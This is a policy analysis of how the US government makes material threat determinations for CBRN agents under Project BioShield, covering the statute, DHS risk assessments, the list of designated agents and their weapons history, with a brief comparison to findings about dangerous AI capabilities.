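# Material threat determinations under Project BioShield, and what they suggest for findings about dangerous AI capabilities

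## What is a material threat determination, and why did Congress create it?

A material threat determination is a formal finding by the US Secretary of Homeland Security that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) agent endangers the American population enough to affect national security. Anthrax, smallpox and plague are among the agents that have received one. The Secretary can make the finding even if no one has attacked the country with the agent, and without naming anyone who plans to. The finding matters mostly because it lets the Department of Health and Human Services use a dedicated federal account, the Special Reserve Fund, to buy medical countermeasures (drugs, vaccines and devices) against that agent, including some that the Food and Drug Administration has not yet approved.

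The *Project BioShield Act* (2004) created the power to make material threat determinations, now codified in title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*. The Secretary of Homeland Security must continually assess current and emerging threats from chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) agents, then determine which present "a material threat against the United States population sufficient to affect national security."

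Those thirteen words are the entire test. The statute defines "security countermeasure," "stockpile," "special reserve fund" and "advanced research and development," but not "material" or "sufficient." Congress left the threshold to the Secretary's judgement, setting no minimum number of deaths, probability of attack or level of confidence in the intelligence. Suppose a nerve agent released in one subway station would kill a few hundred people. Whether that would affect national security depends on whether the Secretary counts only the deaths or also the fear and political aftermath, and the statute allows either.

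The procedure is less open-ended. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and other agency heads as appropriate, and must use all relevant information the department is entitled to, at any level of classification. Four congressional committees must be promptly notified of each new determination, and the two Secretaries must send Congress all current determinations by March 15 of each year. Before the government buys any countermeasures, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must also assess how exposure to the agent would affect public health and decide whether countermeasures are necessary. An agent could therefore, in principle, be a material threat for which the government buys nothing.

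A material threat determination requires no triggering event, and the provision sets no end date for it. The Secretary of Health and Human Services makes the better-known public health emergency declaration when an outbreak or attack has happened or is close at hand, and that declaration lapses after 90 days unless renewed. The BioShield Act also lets the Secretary temporarily authorize the use of unapproved products during an emergency. According to *The Project BioShield Act*, a 2012 review by the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress, those authorizations lasted a year unless renewed, and the health department issued several during the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

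### A product with one possible buyer

In the fall of 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, someone sent anthrax through the US mail. The mailings hit Capitol Hill, New York and Florida and reinforced the case for the law, according to ScienceBlog's *Bush signs $5.6 billion BioShield legislation*. The Congressional Research Service reports that after that year's attacks, both the administration and Congress concluded that the country needed new medicines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) agents.

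According to the White House fact sheet *President Details Project BioShield* (2003), the available smallpox vaccines differed little from those the public had last used in the 1960s, and some treatments for radiation and chemical exposure had barely changed since the 1970s. Treatment of heart disease and many cancers had improved greatly over the same decades.

The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that many people blamed the shortage of countermeasures on the lack of a significant market. Diseases such as anthrax and plague are so rare in the United States that they create almost no ordinary demand. Baxter, a healthcare manufacturer, told the Senate that its vaccine projects had to compete for research money with each other and with everything else the firm might develop. It said vaccines were often the less appealing investment, even before considering the uncertain market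 for products against bioterrorism.

The federal government might be the only large customer for a new anthrax treatment. A company would have to spend years and millions of dollars developing one without knowing whether the government would buy it or at what price. Officials could change their minds in the meantime. They could also wait until the company had spent its money and then bargain hard, since the company would have nobody else to sell to. Research grants did not solve this, because they paid for the work but did not guarantee sales. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, told Congress that the government already had programs to "push" research along and now needed to "pull" products out of companies by creating a market for them.

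Much of this testimony came from firms that stood to gain from a guaranteed buyer, which is a reason for some caution. But the basic claim is hard to dispute for a disease like smallpox, which no longer occurs naturally. President George W. Bush made the same point about the government in a speech at the National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency. He said the country already knew how to make some of the vaccines and drugs it needed but "had little reason to do so" while the diseases were so rare (White House, *President Discusses Measures to Protect the Homeland from Bioterrorism*, 2003).

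### From the 2003 proposal to the 2004 Act

Bush had proposed the idea to Congress a few days before that speech, in his State of the Union address of January 28, 2003. He asked for almost $6 billion to make vaccines and treatments available against agents like anthrax, botulinum toxin, Ebola and plague. He said the country had to assume that its enemies would use these diseases as weapons, and that "we must act before the dangers are upon us" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2003).

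The determination later put roughly that reasoning into legal form, with officials assuming hostile intent and asking what the agent could do. In the same address, Bush used a similar argument against waiting for an imminent threat from Iraq, and the stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons he described were never found. A mistake about smallpox has different consequences, because a government that wrongly expects an attack ends up with vaccine it did not need.

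The proposal had three parts, according to the White House fact sheet of February 3. The National Institutes of Health would be able to fund research and hire experts faster. The Food and Drug Administration would be able to release promising treatments in an emergency before full approval. The largest part was a permanent spending authority, with no fixed ceiling, to buy countermeasures as soon as experts believed that they could be made safe and effective. The administration estimated that this part would cost $6 billion over ten years.

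The fact sheet described the two Secretaries working together to evaluate "likely threats" when deciding which agents would qualify. The legislation divided this work between them and left out the word "likely." At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in June 2003, the committee's chairman described the Homeland Security Secretary's role as primarily threat assessment: the Secretary would determine which agents presented a material threat, and countermeasures to those agents would become eligible for purchase with BioShield money. The change in wording may not mean much, since a fact sheet is only a summary, but the test Congress enacted does not require an attack to be likely.

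The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Project BioShield Act of 2003* (2003) recommended passage of the House bill on June 10, and the full House approved it on July 16. The version that became law was the Senate's, S. 15, which President Bush signed on July 21, 2004. Congress had already funded the program through a separate Homeland Security spending law. The President had asked for permanent and indefinite funding authority, but Congress set aside $5.593 billion for ten years.

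According to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*, a comparison of the competing bills, the final Act moved the national medicine stockpile from Homeland Security to the health department and let the government sign contracts up to eight years before it expected delivery. It also allowed purchases of products that had a commercial market, which loosened the link to the original problem, the lack of such a market. Congress dropped a provision that would have let the health department develop countermeasures itself, so the government remained mainly a customer.

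According to the Congressional Research Service, BioShield contracts are available only for products against agents that the Department of Homeland Security has determined to be material threats. A program like this seems to need such a restriction, because one can imagine an attack with almost any toxin or germ, and a promise to buy medicines for attacks that have not happened would otherwise have no clear limit. A formal determination narrows the promise to a list of agents. The list also gives companies some idea of which products the government might buy, although it does not commit the government to buying them.

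After the signing, Agres reported in *Companies On the Fence About Biodefense* that firms had praised the initiative, but most were still waiting for further legislation to make the business more attractive before taking part.

### The agencies involved

Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate prepares a classified material threat assessment for each determination, estimating how many people a plausible, high-consequence attack would expose. The health department uses those estimates to work out how many people would fall ill or die and what medicines they would need. The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), an interagency body that the health department set up in 2006, advises it on needs and priorities. PHEMCE's members also include Homeland Security, Defense, Veterans Affairs, Agriculture and the Executive Office of the President. The Biomedical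 Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress created within the health department in 2006, runs the purchases. The products go into the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of medicines and supplies for emergencies.

### Threat, risk and hazard

Officials in this field use several everyday words in narrow senses, and the differences affect what a determination means. Homeland Security keeps an official glossary, the *DHS Risk Lexicon*. In it DHS (2010) defined the main terms as follows:

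| Term | Meaning in the lexicon | How analysts usually measure it for a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An occurrence, individual, entity or action that has, or indicates, the potential to cause harm | The likelihood that an adversary attempts the attack |
| Vulnerability | A physical feature or way of operating that leaves something open to exploitation or susceptible to a hazard | The likelihood that the attack succeeds if someone attempts it |
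| Consequence | The effect of an event, incident or occurrence | Human, economic, psychological and "mission" effects, the last being damage to an organization's ability to do its job |
| Risk | The potential for an unwanted outcome, as determined by its likelihood and its consequences | A function of threat, vulnerability and consequence |

The lexicon has a worked example. Say there is a 5 percent chance that someone attempts an attack on a facility, a 10 percent chance that the guards fail to stop it, and a 30 percent chance that the security equipment then fails too. The chance of a successful attack is

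0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0015,

or 0.15 percent. The 5 percent is the threat, and the other two figures multiply to a vulnerability of 3 percent. To get from there to risk, an analyst also needs the consequence, meaning the damage that a successful attack would do. Without the 5 percent the calculation cannot start.

A material threat assessment does not estimate the probability that an attacker would use the agent. *National Preparedness* (2011), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for the Senate, nonetheless classed the assessments as "risk assessments." The health department objected in writing that, without that probability, they evaluate only threat, which is one component of risk. GAO accepted that the assessments lack the probability but kept its label, arguing that they measure risk when taken together with the health department's casualty models and Homeland Security's terrorism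 risk assessments, a separate set of studies that do estimate likelihood.

The health department seems to have been right on the narrow point, because a study that assumes a plausible attack cannot show how probable that attack is. The confusion is understandable, since the lexicon defines a "threat" as anything with the potential to do harm but treats it as a likelihood in the calculation. "Material threat" makes sense only under the first meaning.

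This report uses "hazard finding" to mean an official judgement that something could cause grave harm, made without waiting for the harm to occur and without stating how likely it is. For example, the Secretary of Homeland Security can find that smallpox is a material threat whether the chance of an attack next year is one in ten or one in a million, and the finding would read the same in both cases. A judgement that an AI model has a dangerous ability can take the same form. We chose the word "hazard" because it suggests the capacity for harm as distinct from the odds of it. The DHS lexicon uses the word differently, for a source of harm that nobody has aimed at anything, such as a badly maintained storage tank. It would class an anthrax attack as a threat because the attack has a target.

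## How does Homeland Security decide that an agent is a material threat?

Homeland Security bases a determination on a series of studies, most of them classified. It first ranks many agents against each other in a terrorism risk assessment, then reviews the intelligence on those near the top. Next, it conducts material threat assessments, each covering a single agent or class of agents, in which it chooses an attack scenario and models how many people the attack would expose. The Secretary then makes the finding. *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, a federal web page archived in 2020, gives the steps in this order.

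In practice, the process has been less orderly. GAO counted material threat assessments going back to 2004, but Homeland Security did not deliver its first terrorism risk assessment until January 2006, so the earliest assessments of single agents cannot have started from a ranking. The health department can also prompt an assessment. Homeland Security began one on smallpox in 2010 at the health department's request.

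### Ranking the agents

Three presidential directives require the terrorism risk assessments. By June 2011 Homeland Security had issued seven: three on biological agents, two on chemical agents and two on all CBRN agents combined. It planned to issue the first separate assessment of radiological and nuclear agents later that year.

Each assessment combines estimates of how likely terrorists are to attack with a given agent and of what would happen if they succeeded. To estimate the likelihood, analysts judge how vulnerable American population centers are and, partly from intelligence, what an adversary would probably do. Software then works through millions of hypothetical attacks with varying likelihoods and consequences. The results rank agents only relative to one another, so an attack with the top-ranked agent may still be very unlikely.

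The 2006 assessment is classified, but *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) reconstructs how it worked, partly from interviews with officials. The contractor, Battelle, spent nine months ranking 28 human pathogens using probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an event into steps and assigns a probability to each. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the work, and their committee took its basic references on the method from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

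Battelle's analysts considered attackers ranging from groups with access to a state weapons program to people acting alone. They characterized each agent only by its infectious dose and death rate. The results were wide ranges, which the analysts sorted into three bands. About six agents reportedly stood well above the rest.

Some of the intelligence was so uncertain that the analysts ran the model twice, once with the intelligence and expert judgements about terrorists, and once assuming that terrorist groups could obtain every agent. The second run roughly shows how the agents would rank if nothing were known about the terrorists. Because the results are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much the intelligence changed the ranking.

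An agent can rank high even if an attack with it is unlikely. Suppose terrorists have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking with one agent next year, and the attack would cause 100,000 casualties. They have a 1 in 10 chance of attacking with a second agent, which would cause 500. Multiplying probability by casualties gives an average of 100 casualties a year for the first agent and 50 for the second, so the first ranks higher even though an attack with it is a hundred times less likely. Estimating real terrorism risk takes more than multiplication, and the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) rejected simply multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences to do it. But any ranking that gives weight to consequences can put an agent at the top even if it is unlikely to be used.

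### From intelligence to a scenario

For the highest-ranked agents, Homeland Security next reviews the intelligence on who might acquire and use them. GAO's *Biodefense* (2017) describes the information used in the biological risk assessments. Intelligence agencies report on adversaries' ability to acquire, produce, alter and release an agent, and on possible targets, such as a transportation hub. Homeland Security also gathers information on terrorist organizations' money and technical resources. Its assessments focus on terrorists, while the Defense Intelligence Agency generally focuses on foreign governments.

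The Secretary's legal duty to use all relevant information, whatever its classification, matters most at this step. The duty covers information the Secretary is already entitled to under a separate provision of the U.S. Code, *Access to information*. Unless the President directs otherwise, the Secretary can request material from other agencies or arrange routine access to it, including to their electronic databases. Analysts therefore cannot set a secret report aside just because the department will announce the finding publicly. But an assessment built on secret reports becomes secret too, which, according to Okutani, is why the 2006 ranking had to be classified.

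Homeland Security then asks intelligence officials to define the scenario. They look for plausible, high-consequence attacks by terrorists seeking to cause as many casualties as possible. The scenario covers, in general terms, how an attacker would obtain and produce the agent, how effectively it would spread, the size of the release and the weather. In its 2011 reply to GAO, Homeland Security called these "consensus scenarios." It usually discussed them with the health department first, although its practice varied between assessments.

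The archived web page has the phrase "highly plausible consequence scenario," which is probably a garbled version of "plausible, high-consequence." "Plausible" here seems to mean only that some adversary could carry out the attack, whereas "highly plausible" sounds like a forecast. Officials deliberately choose severe attacks from among those that pass this test. That makes sense for planning a stockpile, since one that could cope only with a small attack would fail in a severe one. But it makes the scenario a poor guide to a typical attack, because many attempts would presumably fail or do much less damage.

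### Counting the people exposed

Analysts model the scenario to estimate how many people would receive each level of dose. A single total of people exposed would be much less useful, because a larger dose usually makes a larger share of people ill.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release reaches 100,000 people. Of these, 80,000 receive a low dose that makes 1 percent of them ill, 15,000 receive a medium dose that makes 30 percent ill, and 5,000 receive a high dose that makes 90 percent ill. The number of illnesses is

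800 + 4,500 + 4,500 = 9,800.

If all 100,000 had received the low dose, only 1,000 would have fallen ill.

For this calculation, Homeland Security supplies the numbers of people and the health department works out the illness rates. GAO reports that the health department uses data on how much of an agent causes infection and how long symptoms take to appear. Some of its models also allow for differences in age, weight and lung function. Other models compare responses, for example by varying how quickly officials detect the attack and hand out medicine. The health department had issued 19 of these modeling reports by 2011.

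Under the U.S. Code, the health department must assess the consequences of exposure to agents that the Homeland Security Secretary has already identified as material threats. Read literally, this means the Secretary can decide based on how many people an attack would expose, before anyone has officially estimated how many would die. In practice, the health department does not always seem to wait for a determination. By 2011 it had modeled attacks with five classes of chemical agents, although no determination at that time covered a chemical. So a Secretary may well have casualty estimates before making a determination.

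### The Secretary's decision

The Secretary of Homeland Security makes the final decision after consulting the Secretary of Health and Human Services. By June 2011 Homeland Security had assessed 17 agents and determined that 14 of them were material threats. Because the assessments are classified, outsiders cannot tell how the Secretaries decided which agents qualified.

Being consulted also does not give the health department control over the result. Its officials told GAO that they had generally not taken part in key decisions about how to develop an assessment, and that earlier involvement would make the assessments more useful to them. If the scenario leaves out something that affects treatment, the health department has to plan its purchases without that information.

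### What laboratory work adds

Some of the numbers in these models come from experiments. The Science and Technology Directorate, Homeland Security's research arm, runs the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Its scientists study, for example, how virulent an agent is, how long it remains stable and whether existing medicines work against it. The directorate has a separate center for chemicals, which *Chemical Security Analysis Center* (Fox, 2019) describes as focused on understanding and reducing toxic chemical threats.

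NBACC chooses its projects largely by looking for weak points in the biological risk assessment. According to GAO, officials give priority to missing data that are both highly uncertain and important to the estimated consequences. For example, if scientists disagreed by a factor of ten about the dose that causes an infection, an experiment on that question would have a higher priority if the two figures led to very different casualty estimates than if the estimate barely changed. Between 2010 and 2017, NBACC's results led to updated data on eight agents in the risk assessment.

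The analysts behind the 2006 ranking tried to find scientific support for every assertion, and sometimes discovered that a fact experts had taken for granted had no published basis. In 2007 NBACC was running between 35 and 50 projects a year. It spent most of its budget on traditional agents and did a small amount of work on emerging and enhanced ones. Okutani reports that many biodefense experts had raised concerns about what such research meant for American compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons, and about other countries copying it.

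Even good experiments can show only what an agent does, not whether anyone wants to use it. To judge intent, Homeland Security depends on intelligence about people who are trying to hide their plans, and the answer can change quickly if a group breaks up or recruits a skilled scientist. Judging an adversary's capability takes both kinds of evidence. Laboratory work can help establish how hard a task is, but intelligence has to establish whether a particular group has the people and money to do it.

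American planners mixed up these kinds of evidence during the Second World War. In 1942 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that biological warfare was "distinctly feasible." Once officials accepted that, Okutani argues, they stopped asking how likely it was and focused on what the weapons could do. They had little solid intelligence, so they assumed their enemies had already made the same progress as American and British scientists. One wartime estimate called it "safe to assume" that the Germans had made much further advances in experiments with anthrax.

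It turned out that Germany had no biological weapons program. The United States had spent more than $44 million on its own program by the end of the war, or about $500 million in 2006 dollars. Okutani calls the planning flawed and some of the work unnecessary in hindsight. That seems fair about Germany, but Japan did have a program and used it, though not in the way American planners expected. Officials who dismissed the danger for lack of intelligence would therefore also have been wrong. The planners knew what the weapons could do and mistakenly treated that as evidence of what the enemy was doing.

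### Does a material threat assessment measure risk?

The health department relied on the same distinction in 2011 when it objected to GAO calling these studies "risk assessments", since they give no probability of an attack. The department had complained before, and said GAO had replied that it preferred to use "risk" in a more generic way.

GAO's published answer was more careful. GAO pointed out that the material threat assessments cover threat and vulnerability, while the health department's models cover consequences and vulnerability. It argued that these, together with the terrorism risk assessments, measure risk as the departments themselves define it.

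That is a reasonable description of the whole set of studies, but the Secretary's finding concerns one agent and draws on that agent's material threat assessment. Someone who sees only the finding gets none of the likelihoods from the other studies. Agents usually get an assessment because they ranked high, and likelihood is part of that ranking, so a determination is some evidence that officials took the possibility of an attack seriously. The evidence is weak because the ranking mixes likelihood with consequences, and at least some assessments did not start from a ranking.

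A determination means that Homeland Security considers an attack with the agent plausible, and that the Secretary believes such an attack could affect national security. Someone with access to the exposure estimate can also work out how much medicine the country would need if that attack happened. Neither the determination nor the estimate shows that an attack is likely, that it has become more likely since last year, or that the agent deserves more money than another one with a determination. An agent without a determination may still be dangerous, since Homeland Security may never have assessed it.

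The missing probability can completely change whether a purchase is worthwhile. Imagine a vaccine that costs $500 million, lasts ten years and would save 50,000 lives in an attack:

| Chance of an attack each year | Average lives saved over ten years | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 5,000 | About $100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 5 | About $100 million |

The first purchase is excellent, but the second is very hard to justify when the same money could save far more people through ordinary medical care. The Secretary could make the same determination in both cases, so an official choosing between them has to get the probability from somewhere else or make a judgement without it. Homeland Security gave a similar general warning in its reply to GAO, asking other agencies to understand the assessments' intended uses and limitations before relying on them.

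### Who does the work in 2026?

In 2011 the Chemical and Biological Division of the Science and Technology Directorate produced both kinds of assessment. In 2017 GAO still placed the work in the directorate, whose Chemical and Biological Defense Division led the main efforts to understand bioterrorism threats. More recent public accounts are less specific. ASPR (2026), the part of the health department responsible for emergency preparedness, wrote in August that Homeland Security works with intelligence agencies to understand adversaries and deliberate threats, but it did not name the office.

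The Science and Technology Directorate probably still prepares the material threat assessments, though the public evidence does not settle it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the directorate separately from the Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction, whose name might suggest that it does this work. In September 2026 the directorate's leaders said that biosurveillance, meaning the detection and countering of biological, chemical and agricultural threats, was one of its top three priorities, and they promised large investments and new staff (Wilkinson, 2026). The directorate is therefore still active in the field, but detecting an attack is a different job from assessing what an attack could do.

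Homeland Security's intelligence functions may also move. The fiscal year 2027 budget request proposes merging them into the Secretary's office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. That could change which office the department's own intelligence staff belong to without changing who runs the models.

Homeland Security has changed some details of the method. For the 2008 biological assessment, it planned to add more properties of each agent, more enhanced agents, and the effect of the "worried well," people who seek care after an attack even though they are not ill. It also set up standing groups of experts from several agencies, which met every one to three months to examine the results, and a separate group of intelligence specialists. After 2011, it planned to update the risk assessments every four years instead of every two. The next biological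 assessment was due in 2014 but may have been late, since GAO used versions dated 2010 and 2016 in its 2017 review.

The basic sequence appears to have lasted longer. GAO's 2011 audit and the web page archived in 2020 both describe a severe but plausible scenario, an estimate of exposures by dose, and a handover to the health department. ASPR's 2026 account is much less detailed, but it also starts with intelligence about adversaries and adds an estimate of each threat's potential to cause a public health emergency. It also covers natural outbreaks, and the result is a list of "priority threats" for PHEMCE, which is not the same as a set of material threat determinations.

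ASPR describes PHEMCE's mission as preparing for "highly unlikely events," then asks how to narrow the possible threats to "what is most likely." These can be consistent, because some unlikely events are more likely than others. But a reader could easily conclude that a place on the list is a prediction.

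## Which agents are on the list, and had any of them been used in an attack?

The latest public list of material threats has 18 entries. Twelve are biological, five are chemical, and one covers radiological and nuclear agents together. Only anthrax had been used in a terrorist attack on the United States before the Secretary found it to be a material threat. Most of the others had some history as weapons abroad, though, in government programs or among armies and terrorist groups.

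The list comes from ASPR's *PHEMCE High-Priority Threats* (2024), where an asterisk marks each agent that the Secretary of Homeland Security has found to be a material threat. A few agents in that document, such as chlorine and pandemic influenza, have no asterisk and are included because PHEMCE's leaders consider them dangerous. A separate ASPR web page, *PHEMCE Priority Threats*, has the same entries.

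### How the list grew

Homeland Security had made four determinations by July 2005, a year after the BioShield Act became law. According to Government Executive's *HHS, DHS officials defend cooperative efforts*, Representative Bennie Thompson asked at a House hearing that month why there were "only" four, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept a list of more than 60 agents to review. The officials did not answer him directly, but one expected to finish assessments of plague, tularemia, radiological devices and nerve agents by the end of the year.

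| Public record | Agents with a determination |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | Anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, radiological and nuclear devices |
| April 2007 | Added: multidrug-resistant anthrax, plague, tularemia, glanders, melioidosis, typhus, and the Ebola, Marburg and Junin viruses |
| June 2011 | No change |
| 2024 | Added: SARS coronaviruses, nerve agents, hydrogen cyanide, cyanide salts, vesicants (blistering agents such as mustard gas), and pharmaceutical-based agents, including opioids. Junin virus no longer appears |

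These dates show when an agent's determination had become public, which may be well after the Secretary made it. No law expressly requires Homeland Security to publish a determination. *Not-So-Public Material Threat Determinations* (Koblitz and Clissold, 2020) dates the Ebola determination to September 2006 but reports finding no notice of it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until a list appeared there in April 2007.

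The official counts are confusing too. GAO told a House subcommittee in April 2011 that there were 13 determinations (Bascetta 2011, *Public Health Preparedness*). Two months later it counted 14, out of 17 agents assessed. The difference probably comes from how GAO counted radiological and nuclear agents, not from a new determination. It listed them separately, alongside 12 biological agents. Counting the two together, as officials had done in 2005, gives 13.

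Junin virus, which causes a hemorrhagic fever found in Argentina, is not on the 2024 list. It may have lost its determination, or it may have kept it but stopped being a high priority for PHEMCE, since the list includes only material threats that are also high priorities. ASPR still names the virus's family, the arenaviruses, among the groups that could produce a new epidemic.

### Where the first choices came from

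The first four determinations came before the first terrorism risk assessment, of January 2006, so no ranking could have guided them. By mid-2011, radiological and nuclear devices had been on the list for about six years but still had no separate risk assessment.

Officials had largely settled the early priorities in 2003, before the Act existed. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2007) explained in the Federal Register that purchases in the program's first two years followed requirements that Cabinet departments and the White House had worked out in 2003. Those purchases targeted the same four threats that received the first determinations, so the Secretary's findings seem to have legally formalized choices officials had already made.

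Stewart Simonson, the health department's preparedness chief, gave a similar impression at the 2005 hearing. He called anthrax and smallpox the "low-hanging fruit" because, he said, everyone agreed that they were the highest priorities, and medicines against them already existed or were well along in development. Progress on medicines is a sensible reason to buy one product before another, but it has nothing to do with how dangerous an agent is. It may also have affected which agents Homeland Security assessed first.

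The determinations for the nine biological agents added by April 2007 could have drawn on the 2006 ranking, and at least the one for Ebola came after it. But the 2007 list cannot consist only of the agents that stood out in the ranking. Only about six reportedly did, while the list covers eleven biological agents, counting both forms of anthrax as one, so several must have ranked lower.

A well-informed outsider could have guessed most of the biological list from public information. CDC had a public list whose top category, A, was for agents with the greatest potential to cause mass casualties. Category A contained smallpox, anthrax, plague, botulism, tularemia and the viral hemorrhagic fevers, which include Ebola, Marburg and Junin. CDC put the hemorrhagic fever viruses in that category in 1999, according to the Center for Health Security's *Fact Sheets*. Category A therefore included eight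 of the eleven agents on the biological list. The other three are glanders and melioidosis, which are related bacterial diseases, and typhus.

The Center for Health Security names Rift Valley fever and yellow fever, along with Ebola, Marburg and Junin, as viruses that experts considered especially serious threats, but Rift Valley fever and yellow fever have no determination. The classified work may have decided the outcome for agents like these, but it does not seem to have overturned many judgements that scientists had already made in public.

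### The three agents without a determination in 2011

GAO did not name the three agents that Homeland Security had assessed by June 2011 without finding them to be material threats. One was almost certainly the volatile nerve agents, such as sarin, which evaporate easily. In 2007, HHS reported that Homeland Security had estimated how many people an attack with them would expose, but HHS listed no determination for them, and there was still no chemical on the list four years later. Consistent with this, GAO noted in a second audit, from October 2011, that HHS's 2007 priorities covered every material threat plus one "additional chemical agent."

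The other two were probably chemicals as well, because the health department's casualty models covered five classes of chemicals by then, and those models start from Homeland Security's exposure figures. With five classes and only three assessments, one assessment may have covered several classes. Q fever and Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which are biological, are also candidates, because the health department's report on typhus covered them and neither has appeared on a public list of determinations.

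Homeland Security has not publicly explained why the three did not receive determinations. HHS wrote in 2007 that some threats "did not rise to the level" of a determination, which suggests that somebody compared them with a threshold. It also said that more determinations might follow if technology or officials' understanding changed.

There may have been a more practical reason in the case of nerve agents. The government had been placing antidotes around the country since 2003, using the stockpile's ordinary budget. Because these purchases did not need the Special Reserve Fund, a determination would have made little difference to them. The two departments were also in a dispute that was still unresolved in May 2011. In 2008 Homeland Security had drafted an agreement on how to issue statements about material threats, but the health department refused to sign it, partly because it wanted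 more say over the data and assumptions in the assessments. No agent appears to have been added to the list between 2007 and 2011, although no public evidence shows that the dispute was the cause.

### Had anyone used these agents as weapons?

The table below gives the strongest public evidence for each group of agents. Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet program comes from scientists who left it, so the entries on that program are less certain than the ones about attacks.

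| Agent | Closest category | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Used in an attack on the US | The 2001 letters |
| Multidrug-resistant anthrax | State program | Soviet scientists reportedly engineered strains that resisted several antibiotics |
| Smallpox | State program | The Soviet Union reportedly produced it as a weapon |
| Botulinum toxin | Used or sought elsewhere | The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread it; Iraq loaded it into bombs |
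| Plague | Used elsewhere | Japanese forces spread it in China during the Second World War |
| Tularemia | State program | Several countries developed it as an aerosol |
| Glanders | Used elsewhere | German agents infected horses and mules in the First World War |
| Melioidosis, typhus | State program | Government programs studied both as possible weapons |
| Ebola, Marburg | Sought elsewhere | Aum Shinrikyo reportedly looked for Ebola in Africa; the Soviet Union reportedly worked on Marburg |
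| Junin virus | State program | The Soviet Union reportedly worked on it |
| Radiological agents | Used or sought elsewhere | Chechen separatists left radioactive cesium in a Moscow park in 1995 |
| Nuclear agents | Used elsewhere | The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 |
| Nerve agents | Used elsewhere | Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 |
| Vesicants | Used elsewhere | Armies used mustard gas in the First World War and the Iran–Iraq War |
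| Cyanides | Used in the US, but in a product tampering | Someone poisoned painkiller capsules in the Chicago area in 1982, killing seven people |
| Opioids | Used elsewhere | Russian forces pumped an opioid aerosol into a Moscow theater in 2002 to end a siege, and more than 100 hostages died |
| SARS coronaviruses | None known | No known use as a weapon |

Of the 14 agents that had determinations in 2011, only ordinary anthrax had been used in an attack on Americans at home. The other 13 all had some reported history as weapons abroad, even if it was only a government's research. Determinations are therefore usually made before an agent has been used in an attack on the United States, but officials had more than speculation to go on, because some government or group had at least tried to turn most of these agents into weapons.

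A state program shows that a weapon is possible for a government with laboratories, test ranges and years to spend, but not necessarily for terrorists. As few as ten inhaled tularemia bacteria can cause disease, according to the Center for Health Security, but a small group would still have to grow the bacteria, keep them alive and spread them in the right form. State programs can also help terrorists more directly, because a group that steals a finished weapon can skip most of the difficult steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons* describes experts' concerns about the security of Libyan and Syrian stocks, which reportedly included sarin and mustard gas in Syria's case.

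Past use does not seem to decide which agents get a determination, or when. The Tokyo nerve agent attack killed 12 people and injured several thousand, according to Domestic Preparedness. A private group carried it out, and Homeland Security's assessments focus on that kind of attacker. Yet nerve agents still had no determination 16 years later, while typhus, which no terrorist group is known to have used, had been on the list since at least 2007.

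Chlorine's absence from the list is even more surprising. It was the first major lethal gas of the First World War, and attackers in Iraq and Syria have used it this century. Military planners sort chemical weapons into nerve, blister, blood and choking agents, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2024 list has determinations for the first three groups but none for chlorine or phosgene, the main choking agents, even though PHEMCE considers both a high priority. The public record does not establish why. Perhaps too few people are exposed in Homeland Security's scenarios, or perhaps there is no promising drug that would need the fund.

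### Anthrax

By July 2005, the Secretary of Homeland Security had determined that anthrax was a material threat. The public case was unusually strong. In the 2001 attacks, 11 people developed inhalational anthrax, the form caused by breathing in spores, and five of them died despite intensive care and several antibiotics. Tsai and Morris (2015), in *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax*, put the historical death rate at about 90 percent, so modern treatment had roughly halved it, to 45 percent.

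Antibiotics kill the bacteria but do nothing about the toxin already released, and a patient with enough toxin in the blood can die after the infection is under control. So the country could have plenty of antibiotics and still lose many people who started treatment late. Tsai and Morris also cite modeling in which an outdoor release makes a substantial share of the people exposed ill even if health officials respond promptly. Tsai worked for BARDA, which had paid for part of the drug's development, but the deaths in 2001 are evidence of the danger of late treatment that doesn't depend on a model.

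According to Kadlec's *Renewing the Project BioShield Act*, al Qaeda also had an anthrax program, organized by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. An al Qaeda affiliate in Yemen publicly declared that it intended to use chemical and biological weapons against American population centers. Such a declaration is good evidence of intent but very weak evidence that the group could carry out an attack.

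When the Secretary made the finding, investigators had not publicly identified the sender of the anthrax letters. The Justice Department eventually concluded that he was a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. An assessment focused on al Qaeda would have been wrong about who carried out the only anthrax attack the country had experienced, though still right that someone could obtain and use the agent. A finding that does not have to name an enemy can avoid that mistake.

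The most important parts of the government's case remain secret. Outsiders do not know how much anthrax Homeland Security assumed an attacker would release, where, or how many people it would reach. They also do not know how the Secretary concluded from that number that an attack would affect national security. They cannot infer this from the 2001 letters, because an attack that kills five people is very different from one severe enough to justify a national stockpile. The health department later produced four modeling reports on anthrax, some of which compared the cost and effectiveness of different responses, so it evidently needed more than a casualty count from one scenario.

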